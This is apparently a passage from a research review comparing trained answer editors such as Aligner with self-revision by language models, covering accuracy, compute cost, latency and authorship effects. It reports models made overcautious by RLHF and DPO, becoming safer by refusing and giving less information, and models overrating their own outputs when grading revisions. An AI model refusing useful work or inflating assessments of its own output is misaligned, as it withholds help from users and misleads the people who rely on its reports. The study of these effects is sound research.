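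The experiment used Alpaca-7B and the 13B and 70B versions of Alpaca2. A 7B editor supplied the answers for the two smaller models, and a 13B editor supplied them for the largest. The table shows the change, in percent, after retraining, averaged over BeaverTails and HarmfulQA.

| Retrained model | Method | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | Supervised fine-tuning | +14.0 | +63.7 |
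| Alpaca-7B | RLHF | −38.9 | +62.6 |
| Alpaca-7B | DPO | −51.3 | +57.1 |
| Alpaca2-13B | Supervised fine-tuning | +28.4 | +59.6 |
| Alpaca2-13B | RLHF | +21.6 | +43.9 |
| Alpaca2-13B | DPO | −9.6 | +68.4 |
| Alpaca2-70B | Supervised fine-tuning | +8.2 | +61.6 |

Supervised fine-tuning improved both safety and helpfulness every time. RLHF and DPO made the models much safer but usually less helpful, because the models became too cautious and gave less information. Ji and colleagues note that a model can become safer just by refusing. They attribute the loss of helpfulness to RLHF's two stages, in which errors in the reward model can distort the training that follows. That can't be the whole explanation, since DPO has no separate reward model and did worse.

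A more likely cause is how the two kinds of training use an edit. In supervised fine-tuning, the edited answer is the target, so a model that reproduces it has nothing more to learn from that example. Preference training rewards the difference between the draft and the edit. If most edits make a draft more cautious, the model may learn to be more cautious than any of the edited answers. Ji and colleagues didn't test this.

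The experiment is also weaker evidence about strong models than its name suggests. According to a note under the results, Alpaca-7B wrote all the drafts. The 13B and 70B models therefore learned from edited versions of its answers, and the editors never corrected the stronger models' own work. All three upstream models also lacked safety training, which left a lot of room to improve harmlessness. The results show that a larger model can learn safer behavior from a smaller editor, but not that the editor can find faults in answers it could not have written.

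### Why good drafts are easy to spoil

Repair and damage rates could explain most of these results. This is an inference, because the three groups report total scores or net win rates, not how many drafts the editor repaired or damaged.

Suppose that an upstream model answers a share *p* of questions correctly, and that an editor ignores the draft and gives a correct answer of its own with probability *e*. Its repair rate is then *e* and its damage rate is 1 − *e*. Putting these into the formula for a single revision gives a change in accuracy of

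(1 − *p*)*e* − *p*(1 − *e*) = *e* − *p*.

The edited answers are exactly as accurate as the editor is alone, so editing helps only if the editor is better than the upstream model. Now suppose that the editor copies a share *c* of the drafts without regard to their quality and replaces the rest. The change becomes

(1 − *c*)(*e* − *p*).

When an editor is weaker than the model it edits, copying some drafts unchanged reduces the damage but can't by itself improve the answers. To improve them, the editor has to rewrite wrong drafts more often than right ones.

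Suppose an upstream model is right 90% of the time and an editor would be right 60% of the time alone. If the editor replaces every draft, accuracy falls by 30 points. If it copies a random 95% of drafts and replaces the rest, accuracy falls by 1.5 points. If it rewrites 30% of the wrong drafts and only 1% of the right ones, it repairs 18% of the wrong drafts and damages 0.4% of the right ones, so accuracy rises by 1.4 points. This estimate is optimistic because the questions a strong model gets wrong are usually hard. If the editor answers only 20% of these hard questions correctly, the gain is 0.2 points.

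When LMCor is given a single draft, it seems to mostly replace it, since its results hardly depended on which version of PaLM had written the draft. With several drafts, it could compare them and keep what they had in common, and it lost much less. The 1B Aligner behaves similarly to LMCor with a single draft. On Llama's summaries, it scored closer to a 1B model alone than to the draft.

Ji and colleagues' editor neither helped nor harmed GPT-4's answers on mathematics, perhaps because it mostly copied them. They suggest that the editor tends to copy when a question is unlike its training data. On harmlessness, GPT-4 often gave curt refusals, which were easy to recognize, and the editor had been trained to rewrite such answers. It may have been better at harmlessness than GPT-4 was without special instructions, so it could improve GPT-4's answers without being very selective about which ones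 it changed.

Researchers could test this explanation by scoring each draft and its edit separately and by running the editor's base model without a draft. The results would show how often the editor rewrites right and wrong drafts, and whether its rewrites are better than the answers its base model gives alone. If an editor rewrites right drafts about as often as wrong ones, its developers could add a separate check before it runs, as Ngweta and colleagues did with their inspectors. But the check has to detect a strong model's errors, and Tyen and colleagues' small trained model had trouble even locating errors on tasks it hadn't been trained on.

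## Trained editors and self-revision compared directly, with their costs

Improving a draft is a fairly weak test of an editor, since the upstream model might have improved the draft just as much if prompted to revise it. A developer choosing between an editor and self-revision needs to know which gives the better final answer and how much each costs to run.

### Aligner against prompted self-revision

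Ji and colleagues compared their 7B editor with two kinds of self-correction on four upstream models. In the first, the models revised their drafts using the prompts from Constitutional AI, without the training that normally follows. In the second, self-critique, each model commented on its answer and then rewrote it. The table shows the net win rate of the revised answers against the drafts, in percent.

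| Upstream model | Measure | Constitutional AI prompts | Self-critique | 7B editor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Helpfulness | 20.0 | 26.6 | 17.5 |
| GPT-4 | Harmlessness | 9.7 | 15.3 | 26.9 |
| Alpaca2-7B | Helpfulness | 20.0 | 30.1 | 36.6 |
| Alpaca2-7B | Harmlessness | 24.1 | 14.4 | 58.9 |
| Beaver-7B | Helpfulness | 5.0 | 12.8 | 15.4 |
| Beaver-7B | Harmlessness | 7.7 | −11.6 | 9.0 |
| Llama2-13B-Chat | Helpfulness | −0.5 | 15.0 | 17.8 |
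| Llama2-13B-Chat | Harmlessness | 27.4 | 11.1 | 19.5 |

The editor scores highest in six of the eight rows. It comes last on GPT-4's helpfulness, behind both prompted methods, and the Constitutional AI prompts improve Llama2-13B-Chat's harmlessness more than the editor does. Ji and colleagues write that the editor outperforms the other methods when both measures are considered. This is true if one adds each model's two scores, although the editor's lead for GPT-4 is small, at 44.4 against 41.9 for self-critique.

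Three of the editor's six wins are by less than 3 points. Its scores are averages over BeaverTails and HarmfulQA, which together have 1,400 questions. With that many questions, a 3-point gap could easily be chance.

Averaged over the four models, the editor and self-critique are nearly the same on helpfulness, at 21.8% and 21.1%. The editor does better on harmlessness, averaging 28.5%, compared with 17.2% for the Constitutional AI prompts and 7.3% for self-critique. This is to be expected, since the editor's training corrections came largely from models told to remove harmful content.

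Much of this advantage comes from the Alpaca2-7B rows, where the editor's two scores match the main results for Alpaca-7B, an older model built on the first Llama. Either the label is wrong, or the table compares prompted revisions of one model with edits of another. Without these rows, self-critique leads on helpfulness by 18.1% to 16.9%, and the editor's lead over the Constitutional AI prompts on harmlessness shrinks from 11.3 points to 3.5.

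A better argument for the editor is that its results were more consistent. Its smallest gain was 9.0%, whereas self-critique made Beaver-7B's answers more harmful. But the choice of upstream models favors the editor, because the table omits all three models whose answers became less helpful on HarmfulQA after the same editor changed them.

GPT-4's success with self-critique fits the results for Self-Refine, which made large gains on tasks scored by preference but modest gains on reasoning (*Beyond Output Critique*, 2026). When the task was to reverse a text's sentiment, for example, GPT-4's refined version won 36.2% of comparisons and its draft won 3.8%. Making an answer more helpful is more like changing a text's sentiment than finding a mistake in a proof, and GPT-4 probably knows more than a 7B editor about what people want from an answer.

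### What this comparison can't settle

Ji and colleagues trained the editor on 50,000 corrections but used only prompts for the other methods. The methods in the table therefore differ both in whether a separate model does the revising and in whether the reviser was trained for it. Results from Kumar and colleagues suggest how much training matters when the reviser stays the same. Revision with Self-Refine's prompts lowered Gemini 1.5 Flash's accuracy on MATH by 1.0 point, while revision after SCoRe training raised it by 4.4. On HumanEval, with Gemini 1.0 Pro, the changes were −1.2 and +12.2 points. A training effect this large could explain several of the editor's wins over prompted self-revision.

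Self-correction results also depend on the prompt. With Kumar and colleagues' own revision prompt, the untrained Gemini 1.5 Flash lost 11.2 points on MATH instead of 1.0. Ji and colleagues don't give the wording of their self-critique prompt or the number of rounds, so it's hard to judge how strong their self-critique baseline was.

Prompts can help an editor as well. When Ji and colleagues prompted their editor to put helpfulness first, its edits beat its ordinary ones by a net 21.7% on GPT-4's answers and 14.0% on Llama3-70B-Instruct's. A similar instruction about harmlessness made almost no difference for GPT-4 (0.2%) and little for Llama3 (2.1%). An editor with the helpfulness instruction might well have matched GPT-4's self-critique, but the comparison used the ordinary editor.

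Each method in the table was also compared only with the draft, not with the other methods. This can rank methods in the wrong order, because a net win rate ignores how much better the winning answer is. Suppose one method greatly improves 30 answers out of 100 and leaves the rest unchanged, while another slightly improves the same 30 and ten more. Against the drafts, the first method scores 30% and the second 40%. In a direct comparison, the first wins 30 times and loses 10.

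Using GPT-4 as the judge adds to the uncertainty. If GPT-4 favored text that resembled its own writing, the editor would have been at a disadvantage in the GPT-4 rows, where the competing draft was GPT-4's. The blind check by human judges did not cover the 7B editor or the prompted methods. GPT-4 was also told to avoid ties where possible, so a trivial difference in wording could count as a full win or loss.

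The three methods used different amounts of computation, which Ji and colleagues don't report. They do note that self-revision often takes several rounds and a longer context.

### Choosing among several drafts

Instead of revising one draft, a developer can have the upstream model write several and keep the best, a method known as best-of-*n*. Ji and colleagues compared edited answers with the best of five and the best of ten drafts for eight open models. The editor won on average on every measure:

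| Editor compared with | Empathy | Summaries | BT helpful | HQ helpful | TruthfulQA | BT harmless | HQ harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best of five | 68.7 | 70.5 | 12.0 | 14.7 | 19.8 | 13.1 | 18.8 |
| Best of ten | 71.5 | 72.4 | 12.3 | 18.7 | 21.6 | 14.5 | 19.0 |

These results are weak evidence about best-of-*n* done well. Picking from ten drafts should work at least as well as picking from five, but the editor's lead was larger against the best of ten in all seven columns. On TruthfulQA, the editor beat the best of five by 19.8%, although the three sizes of editor had beaten the same models' ordinary drafts by only 5% to 8% on average, so the selected drafts seem to have been worse than ordinary ones. Ji and colleagues don't describe how they picked the best draft, and a poor selection method would explain both results. The paper also reports that the editor beat beam search,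 which keeps several partly written answers and extends the most probable ones, but the most probable text is often not the most useful.

Bilal, Mohsin and colleagues (2026), in *Refining Over Resampling*, compare selection with self-revision more carefully, though on mathematics and without a trained editor. The procedure for self-revision is as follows:

1. The model writes eight solutions to a problem independently.
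2. It continues or rewrites each solution, criticizes the result, and corrects it using the criticism.
3. It repeats step 2 three more times.
4. A program takes the most common final answer.

One alternative takes the most common answer among eight unrevised solutions. Another uses a 32B reward model, trained to score mathematics, to pick one of the eight. Like an editor, the reward model is a separate trained model that acts on the drafts, but it can only choose among them. The table gives the percentage of MATH-500 problems solved.

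| Model | One answer | Majority of eight | Reward model's choice | Self-revision, then majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 75.0 | 79.0 | 81.0 | 81.6 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 26.2 | 29.4 | 29.6 | 58.0 |
| Ministral-8B | 56.8 | 59.2 | 61.4 | 65.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 46.4 | 49.8 | 51.0 | 56.2 |

Self-revision did best overall with all four models tested, but not on every test. With Llama 3.1 8B on OlympiadBench, for example, using the reward model scored 24.0%, compared with 22.5% for self-revision.

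The largest gain probably came mostly from writing the solutions out again, with little contribution from finding errors. When Bilal and colleagues removed the criticism step, Qwen2.5-1.5B still solved 55.6% of the problems, nearly twice as many as by majority vote alone. Some of the improvement may have come from replacing first attempts that broke off or had no readable final answer. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, criticism added 1.2 points.

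All the methods start from eight solutions, but they don't all use the same amount of computation. For each solution, self-revision calls the model once to write the first version and three times in each of the four rounds, so eight solutions take 104 calls, compared with 8 without revision. The later rounds did not always improve accuracy. On the AMC, a set of 40 competition problems, Ministral-8B solved 45.0% after two rounds (56 calls) and 42.5% after four.

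The reward model also requires a lot of computation when the upstream model is small. It has about 21 times as many parameters as Qwen2.5-1.5B, so reading the eight solutions takes about 21 times as much computation as writing them. If each later call in self-revision handles about twice as many tokens as the first, self-revision takes about 25 times as much computation as writing the unrevised solutions. For this model, the two methods may therefore have used nearly the same amount of computation. For the 7B and 8B models, self-revision used several times as much as the other method.

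### Training on the same data

To test more fairly whether a separate editor is needed, researchers could train two copies of one model on the same drafts and corrections, one only to edit and the other to write answers and revise them. Both systems would then answer the same new questions within a limit on total computation, and the researchers would compare the final answers.

Kumar and colleagues made a partial comparison of trained editors and self-revision with their Pair-SFT baseline, which trains a single model to answer and revise. Its poor results on MATH don't show how a separate corrector trained on the same data would have done.

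None of the experiments described here includes both a separate editor and a self-correcting model trained on the same data, and none compares a trained editor with self-revision at equal compute. The costs can still be estimated.

### Computing cost per answer

Bilal and colleagues use a common approximation in which a language model performs two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token that it reads or writes. Suppose that a 70B upstream model receives a 50-token question and writes a 200-token draft. It handles 250 tokens and performs

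2 × 70 billion × 250 = 35 trillion operations.

A 7B editor reads the question and the draft and writes a new answer of the same length. It handles 50 + 200 + 200 = 450 tokens and performs

2 × 7 billion × 450 = 6.3 trillion operations.

The edit adds 18% to the computation needed for the draft. If the 70B model instead revises its own draft by writing a 100-token critique and a 200-token revision, it performs 2 × 70 billion × 300 = 42 trillion operations, which adds 120%. This assumes that the system has cached the intermediate results for the question and draft, as systems usually do, so the model doesn't have to process them again. The table gives the same calculation for other designs, leaving out the few tokens needed for instructions.

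| After the draft | Tokens handled | Operations (trillions) | Added cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2B editor | 450 | 1.8 | 5% |
| 7B editor | 450 | 6.3 | 18% |
| 13B editor | 450 | 11.7 | 33% |
| 70B model rewrites without a critique | 200 | 28 | 80% |
| 70B model criticizes and rewrites | 300 | 42 | 120% |
| The same without a cache | 900 | 126 | 360% |
| 70B model writes four more drafts | 800 | 112 | 320% |

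The small editor adds relatively little compute because the upstream model is much larger. With these token counts, an editor uses less compute than self-revision with a critique only if it has fewer than two-thirds as many parameters as the upstream model. A 7B editor adds 180% to the compute of a 7B model's draft, compared with 120% for self-revision. Two of the four upstream models in Ji and colleagues' comparison had 7B parameters, so for those the editor would have used more compute than self-revision, unless self-revision took several rounds or ran without a cache. For Llama2-13B-Chat, the editor adds 97% to the compute of the draft.

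Compute depends on the number of parameters a model uses for each token, which in many large models is now only a fraction of the total. If the 70B model used 10B for each token, the same 7B editor would add 126% to its compute, slightly more than self-revision would. A long chain of thought favors the editor. If the upstream model writes 5,000 tokens of reasoning before its 200-token draft, and the editor reads only the question and the draft, the edit adds less than 1%. Self-revision could double the compute if the model reasons at the same length again.

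Ji and colleagues also suggest that a small model with an editor can replace a larger model where resources are limited. Llama2-7B-Chat with the 7B editor did better than Llama2-13B-Chat, by 5.1% on helpfulness and 32.4% on harmlessness on HarmfulQA. But with the token counts used here, the pair needs 9.8 trillion operations, while the 13B model needs only 6.5 trillion. Llama2-13B-Chat with a 13B editor needs fewer operations than Llama2-70B-Chat (18.2 trillion against 35 trillion), but it did slightly worse.

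A 7B editor takes 6.3 trillion operations, enough for a 70B upstream model to process another 45 tokens. Those tokens could be a few more sentences of answer or two sentences of instructions in the first prompt, and either option is closer to the editor in compute than self-revision is.

Changing the first prompt can improve answers as much as revising them does, but not on every task. Tie and colleagues found that asking for step-by-step reasoning raised average accuracy on GSM8K from 86.5% to 92.0%, about as much as Self-Refine's extra rounds did. The same request lowered HumanEval scores by 12.6 points.

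### Delay before the first word

Chatbots usually display an answer while the model is still writing it. A system that revises complete drafts can't do this, because it has to withhold the draft until the revision begins. Suppose the 70B model writes 40 tokens a second, the 7B editor writes 200, and both read in negligible time.

| Method | First word appears | Answer complete |
|---|---|---|
| Draft shown directly | almost at once | 5 seconds |
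| 7B editor | 5 seconds | 6 seconds |
| 70B model rewrites without a critique | 5 seconds | 10 seconds |
| 70B model criticizes and rewrites | 7.5 seconds | 12.5 seconds |

A small editor therefore adds little to the total time but delays the first word as long as a direct rewrite does. Making the editor smaller hardly shortens this delay, because most of it is spent waiting for the draft. Editing sentence by sentence or adjusting token probabilities does shorten it. Best-of-*n* can write all its drafts in parallel, so it takes about 5 seconds plus the time for selection, but it uses much more computation.

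The extra delay matters less with a reasoning model. At 40 tokens a second, a 5,000-token chain of thought takes about two minutes, and waiting for the draft adds 5 seconds.

Ji and colleagues found that their editor takes about as long to run as a Llama2-Chat model of the same size, and they consider the added delay tolerable, though they don't report it in seconds. For future work, they propose editors of about 0.5B parameters and editing segments of an answer in parallel.

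### Training and upkeep

Unlike prompted self-revision, an editor has to be trained first. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, three times as many as running a model. Ji and colleagues made three passes over 50,000 training examples. If each example has 450 tokens, training a 7B editor this way takes about 2.8 × 10¹⁸ operations. In the example with the 70B model, each edit saves 35.7 trillion operations compared with self-revision, so the editor makes up for its training after about 80,000 answers. Real training runs are less efficient, but even if training took ten times as many operations, the editor would make up for them after about 800,000 answers, which is not many for a popular service.

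The corrections may cost more than the computing. Human annotators wrote roughly 13,500 of them, assuming filtering didn't change the human-written share of the training set. Ji and colleagues paid their annotators an estimated $8 to $9 an hour, so if each correction took ten minutes, the wages would come to about $19,000. The corrections from GPT-4 are an additional expense.

Retraining the upstream model is the other alternative. Ji and colleagues don't show how they calculated their estimates for a 70B upstream model, which were 11.25 times the resources of training a 7B editor for DPO and 22.5 times for RLHF. The figures match a standard count of computer memory exactly. A model in training takes up about 16 bytes per parameter, for its weights, gradients and the optimizer's records, while a model that only runs takes up 2. The totals are then:

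- **Editor:** one model in training, 16 bytes per parameter.
- **DPO:** one model in training and a fixed reference model, 16 + 2 = 18 bytes.
- **RLHF:** two models in training (one that answers and one that estimates future reward), plus a fixed reward model and a fixed reference model, 32 + 4 = 36 bytes.

Dividing by 16 gives 1.125 for DPO and 2.25 for RLHF, and an upstream model ten times the size of the editor makes both figures ten times as large. If Ji and colleagues calculated the figures this way, they describe how much hardware must be available at once, not the length or total cost of training. In the GPU hours that Yang, Liu and colleagues reported for 7B models, multi-objective RLHF used about 8 times as many as the editor, so comparing memory alone can understate the difference.

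Unlike retraining the upstream model, using an editor adds computation to every later answer. Ordinary fine-tuning of the 70B model on the same 50,000 corrections, without the drafts, would take about 1.6 × 10¹⁹ operations, or 5.6 times as many as training the editor. The difference equals the computation needed for about 2 million edits. Beyond that number, fine-tuning takes less computation in total, if it gives equally good answers. The editor keeps its advantage for more edits if it serves several upstream models.

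A 7B editor needs about 14 gigabytes of memory at the usual precision, compared with 140 for the 70B model. A developer who uses the upstream model through a company's API may not own suitable hardware for the editor, and would have to rent it even when no one is asking questions. For a service with few users, paying for the extra tokens of self-revision could be cheaper, even though the editor requires fewer operations according to the formula.

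If a provider replaces the upstream model with a better one, the developer should test the editor again, since edits that used to help may now make good drafts worse. Self-revision prompts also need retesting after such a change, but rewriting a prompt is easier than retraining an editor. Conversations with several turns are another difficulty for the editor. A self-revising model already has the earlier messages in its context, whereas Ji and colleagues trained their editor on single questions and answers and leave longer dialogues to future work.

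## Whether it matters who wrote the answer

Unlike a self-correcting model, an editor has different parameters from the model that wrote the draft, usually trained for correction, and it reads the draft as someone else's text. Aligner's editor, for instance, receives the draft inside its instruction, while in self-correction the draft often appears earlier in the conversation, marked as the model's own reply. A developer needs a second model if the different parameters explain an editor's success, but if the presentation explains it, the developer can get the same benefit by showing the upstream model its draft as though someone else had written it.

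A two-by-two test can separate these explanations:

| | Draft shown as the reviser's own | Draft shown as someone else's |
|---|---|---|
| **The reviser wrote the draft** | ordinary self-correction | self-correction after relabelling |
| **Another model wrote the draft** | an editor misled about authorship | an ordinary editor |

Ji and colleagues compare Aligner (bottom right cell) with self-revision (top left cell), so the presentation of the answer and the model correcting it both change at once. Comparing the two cells in the top row would show the effect of presentation alone, and comparing the two in the right column would show the effect of using another model.

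### The same error in two places

In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) tested the effect of presentation by giving models the same error in two places. A chat model reads a conversation as a series of turns, each marked as the user's or its own. In one condition, Tsui put the error in the user's message, after the question, and the model replied. In the other, Tsui wrote the error into the model's own turn and let the model continue from there. In one example, the question is what 1 + 1 makes, and the error is "The answer is 3." The model explained that the answer is 2 when the error was in the user's message, but ended its turn without adding anything when the error was in its own.

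The first of three question sets had 286 trivial questions like this. The second had 1,313 GSM8K problems with a mistake that GPT-4.1 had planted in the solution, and the third had 448 harder mathematics problems with errors that language models had actually made. Tsui ran 14 open models without reasoning training and used Gemini 2.5 Flash to check their answers. The table gives the average percentage of questions they got right. In the last three rows, Tsui added a single word after the error before the model continued.

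| Where the error stood | Trivial questions | GSM8K | Harder mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's message | 91.0 | 88.1 | 62.0 |
| Model's own turn | 49.9 | 18.3 | 20.0 |
| Own turn, then "Wait" | 95.7 | 79.6 | 50.4 |
| Own turn, then "But" | 92.2 | 61.1 | 43.0 |
| Own turn, then "However" | 89.7 | 60.2 | 43.8 |

Tsui defines the blind spot as

1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's own turn) / (accuracy with the error in the user's message).

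The blind spot is 0% if a model corrects errors in its own turn as often as errors in the user's message, and 100% if it never corrects those in its own turn. The average was 64.5%, and adding "Wait" reduced it by 89.3%. Models varied widely. On the trivial questions, Llama 4 Scout corrected 97.6% of the errors in its own turn, while Qwen3-14B with its reasoning mode off corrected 0.4%. Claude Sonnet 4, a stronger closed model, corrected 99.7% of the trivial errors in the user's message but only 42.7% in its own turn. Four models also had an average blind spot of 62.8% on logic and object-tracking puzzles from Tyen and colleagues' collection.

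These models clearly had the knowledge to correct most of the errors, since they did so when the user made them. But the gap is weaker evidence about editors than its size suggests, because an error in the user's message comes just before a new turn, in which the model has to respond to it, while an error in the model's own turn comes partway through an answer that the model can simply finish. Tsui acknowledges that the design can't separate the effect of this difference from the effect of authorship, and therefore claims only that conversational role matters, not authorship. The self-correction methods described earlier give the model a new turn and ask it to look for faults, so they already do some of what "Wait" does.

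The models had not written these errors either, so the experiment fills the bottom row of the two-by-two test. For the top row, Tsui collected errors that three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters had made themselves and put them in the user's message. The models then reached the right answer in 4.3% to 10.8% of cases, depending on the model and the questions. The rate for the same errors in the model's own turn is zero by definition, not by measurement, because Tsui chose errors that the models had left uncorrected. Some of the recoveries may also come from having a second attempt rather than from the new label. Relabelling therefore fixed at most about a tenth of these models' real errors, far less than one would expect from the headline figure.

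### A missing habit

Tsui attributes this to training data, which rarely shows anyone correcting themselves. In five common datasets for supervised fine-tuning, the median answer contains no words such as "Wait" or "Hold on" that mark a correction. In two large collections of reasoning traces, the median trace contains 30 and 170 of these words, respectively. People who write example answers usually submit a polished version, and synthetic datasets are modeled on those answers.

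To test this, Tsui fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 reasoning traces, which reduced the model's blind spot by 76.0%. On GSM8K, the model's accuracy rose from 1.9% to 36.3% when the error was in its own turn, but fell from 65.2% to 55.6% when the error was in the user's message. A small part of the reduction therefore comes from the model getting worse at correcting the user. More than 98% of the traces came from outside mathematics, which suggests that the model learned a general habit of correcting itself rather than more mathematics.

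Reasoning models had little or no blind spot, and some did slightly better with errors in their own turn. This agrees with Silver and colleagues' finding that R1 recovers from nearly all planted errors. Qwen3-32B is the most useful case because it can run with its reasoning mode on or off. Averaged over the three sets, it recovered from 4.5% of the errors in its own turn with the mode off, 79.3% with the mode off and "Wait" added, and 89.4% with the mode on. The parameters were the same each time, so noticing these errors did not require a different model.

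Tsui also looked for the effect inside two small models, by computing the difference between their average internal activations for errors in the user's message and for errors in the model's own turn. Shifting Llama-3.1-8B's activations along this difference, towards the state for user errors, raised its accuracy on GSM8K from 1.9% to 31.4%, while a random shift of the same size raised it only to 2.8%. So the model's representation of whose turn it is does affect correction, though the shift closed a little under half of the gap. "Wait" hardly moves the activations in this direction, so it must work mainly in some other way.

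### How models rate their own work

A model that overrates its draft is less likely to change it. *Pride and Prejudice* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) measured overrating in six models by subtracting the true quality of an output from the score the model gave it. For translation, the scale ran from −25 to 0, where 0 means no errors. Each model criticized and rewrote its output for up to ten rounds, keeping a new version only if it scored that version higher than the previous one.

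GPT-4 scored its own translations from Yoruba higher than a human rater did, by 8.1 points for the first versions and 14.6 for the tenth revisions. Gemini's gap grew from 9.6 points to 17.6. The rater found no measurable improvement in the translations. In one translation, mice that no longer had diabetes became "four rats without diabetes that have developed diabetes." Over two revisions, GPT-4 changed "At this point" to "Currently" and then to "Presently" but kept the contradiction. The human score began and ended at −11, while GPT-4's own score rose from −11 to 0. When a separate evaluation model with access to a correct translation marked the errors instead, GPT-4 reached −1 in two revisions.

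Part of this growing bias would appear with any scorer, because the procedure keeps whatever scores highest. Suppose a scorer is right on average but gives 2 points too many or too few with equal chance. If the procedure keeps the higher-scoring of two equally good translations, the score it keeps is 2 points too high three times out of four, and 1 point too high on average. An editor that graded its own rewrites would have the same problem. Selection can't explain the 8.1 points of bias that were there before it began, but those could reflect general leniency towards translations from Yoruba.

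Another test by Xu and colleagues suggests that models rate text more generously when it is their own. GPT-4 and Gemini underrated 100 translations by another system. After each model paraphrased the translations, its ratings became more generous relative to their quality, mainly because the paraphrases were worse than the originals but the models judged them to be better.

#### Recognition, familiarity and merit

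*LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024) distinguishes self-preference (favoring one's own text) from self-recognition (telling it apart from other text). A model can favor its own text without recognizing it. The paper linked the two in GPT-4, but later work by Wataoka and colleagues traced the preference to familiarity. Models give higher scores to text they find predictable, which includes their own. If familiarity is the cause, relabelling a draft won't help, because the wording stays the same, but a model with different parameters might well judge it more fairly.

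*Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) used tasks with checkable answers and found that capable models often favor their own answers because those answers are better. But models also favored their own answers when they were wrong, and wrong answers are the drafts a reviser needs to change. Stronger models made fewer errors but showed this harmful preference more strongly when they did err. Reasoning at length before judging reduced the harmful preference.

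Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, come closest to the full two-by-two test, though they measured ratings, not revisions. They varied both who had written a piece of work and whether it appeared in the rating model's own turn or in a user's message in a new conversation. In one experiment, the models rated patches for real software bugs, and tests showed which patches worked. They scored the ratings by the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that a working patch gets a higher rating than a broken one.

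When a model rated its own patch in a new conversation, this figure was 0.99. It fell to 0.92 when the patch was in the model's previous turn, and to 0.89 when the model wrote and rated the patch in one reply. When a model rated another model's patches in these same formats, as though they were its own, the figure stayed at 0.99. The figure therefore fell only when the model had written the patch and the patch appeared in the model's own turn. Merely stating that the model, or another model, had written a patch usually changed the average rating by less than half a point out of 10.

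For this kind of judgment, a developer can solve the problem without a second model by moving the draft to a new conversation. But the score of 0.99 left almost no room for improvement, so a second model might still do better on a harder task. The effect of reasoning is less clear. Khullar and colleagues found that a larger reasoning budget did not consistently reduce the bias, while reasoning helped in the other two studies, and the tasks differ too much to say why the results differ.

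### Does a new label lead to better revisions?

In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) asked Gemma 3 12B to choose between two latitudes for a city, then let it reconsider, usually after advice from a fictitious second model. It changed its answer 13.1% of the time when its first choice was visible and 32.5% when it was hidden. This tendency to stick with a visible first choice disappeared when the prompt attributed that answer to another model. Stating who wrote the answer was enough to change the result, unlike in Khullar and colleagues' ratings.

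However, a model that makes more changes does not necessarily fix more errors. When advice contradicted a hidden first answer, Gemma lowered its confidence 2.58 times as much as Bayes' rule would justify. In *When Identity Skews Debate*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) found that models exchanging answers in groups adopted a peer's view uncritically far more often than they clung to their own. A model that reads its draft as a peer's might therefore trust it too much rather than too little. The paper recommends removing the labels "self" and "peer", which would mean presenting the draft with no author.

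The direct evidence on reviewing documents is weak. *Cross-Context Review* (2026) had a model review work in a new session that contained only the work, on the theory that this avoids the blind spot. Across 30 documents and programs with 150 known errors, it reported an advantage over review in the original session. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) reanalyzed the data and found that the advantage depended on the first run alone. With one doubtful run left out, the F1 score, which combines the share of errors found with the share of reports that were correct, was 28.6% in a new session and 27.1% in the original one. That difference could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.26). The model was asked to review in both conditions, which may be why the gap is much smaller than Tsui's.

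### When models revise each other's drafts

*Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (2026) had Claude Opus 4.7 and Codex GPT-5.5 review their own and each other's programs. Repaired and broken programs are shown here as counts, and the last column is the difference between the two.

| Writer | Reviewer | Repaired | Broken | Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 21 | 6 | +15 |
| GPT-5.5 | Claude | 26 | 5 | +21 |
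| Claude | Claude | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Claude | GPT-5.5 | 3 | 13 | −10 |

Claude was the better reviewer of both models' programs, and GPT-5.5's review made Claude's programs significantly worse than no review. A developer who used GPT-5.5 to catch errors Claude had missed would have ended up with ten fewer working programs.

Adding up the rows helps separate the effect of authorship from that of ability. The two self-reviews together include each model once as writer and once as reviewer, as do the two cross-reviews, so differences in skill should roughly cancel. The self-reviews repaired 24 programs and broke 9, a net gain of 15. The cross-reviews repaired 29 but broke 18, a net gain of 11. These totals show no sign that models are worse at reviewing their own work.

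*Exact Feedback Is Not Control* (2026) comes closest to a test on drafts of equal quality. Llama and three other models (Qwen, Gemma and GLM) revised their own drafts, and Llama also exchanged drafts with each of the others. Each combination covered 240 cases, and 225 to 240 of each model's drafts initially failed. When two models revised the same failed drafts, their final success rates differed by 45.3 to 77.1 percentage points. Changing who wrote the draft while keeping the same reviser made much less difference. Two of the six comparisons favored the other model's drafts by 8 to 9 points, but neither difference was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. A modest benefit from revising another model's draft remains possible.

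An older comparison looks more favorable to revising other models' work. In *RealCritic*, Tang, Li and colleagues (2025) had six models criticize and correct solutions to mathematics problems and multiple-choice questions. The table gives average percent accuracy over eight tests.

| Model | Direct answer | After revising its own | After revising others' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 56.0 | 51.7 | 55.8 |
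| Mistral Large | 58.9 | 57.1 | 61.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-72B | 67.6 | 62.5 | 58.7 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 64.0 | 61.0 | 57.2 |
| GPT-4o | 58.6 | 54.1 | 55.1 |
| o1-mini | 59.3 | 62.6 | 65.6 |

Five of the six models lost accuracy when they revised their own solutions. All six improved on the other models' solutions, a set designed so that only half were correct. But if the models had ignored those solutions and answered the questions themselves, their accuracy would have averaged 60.7%, compared with the 58.9% they reached by revising. Only Mistral Large and o1-mini did better with another model's solution than without one. Most of the apparent advantage of revising others' work therefore comes from the lower initial accuracy of that work.

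Models with different parameters make different mistakes, which is the usual argument for combining them. In another experiment in *Reflection or Re-Generation?*, the two models' errors differed on about 30% of the questions. Showing a model the other's answer sometimes led to a larger change in the first revision than showing it its own, but did not lead to sustained improvement over five rounds.

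### The cells that remain empty

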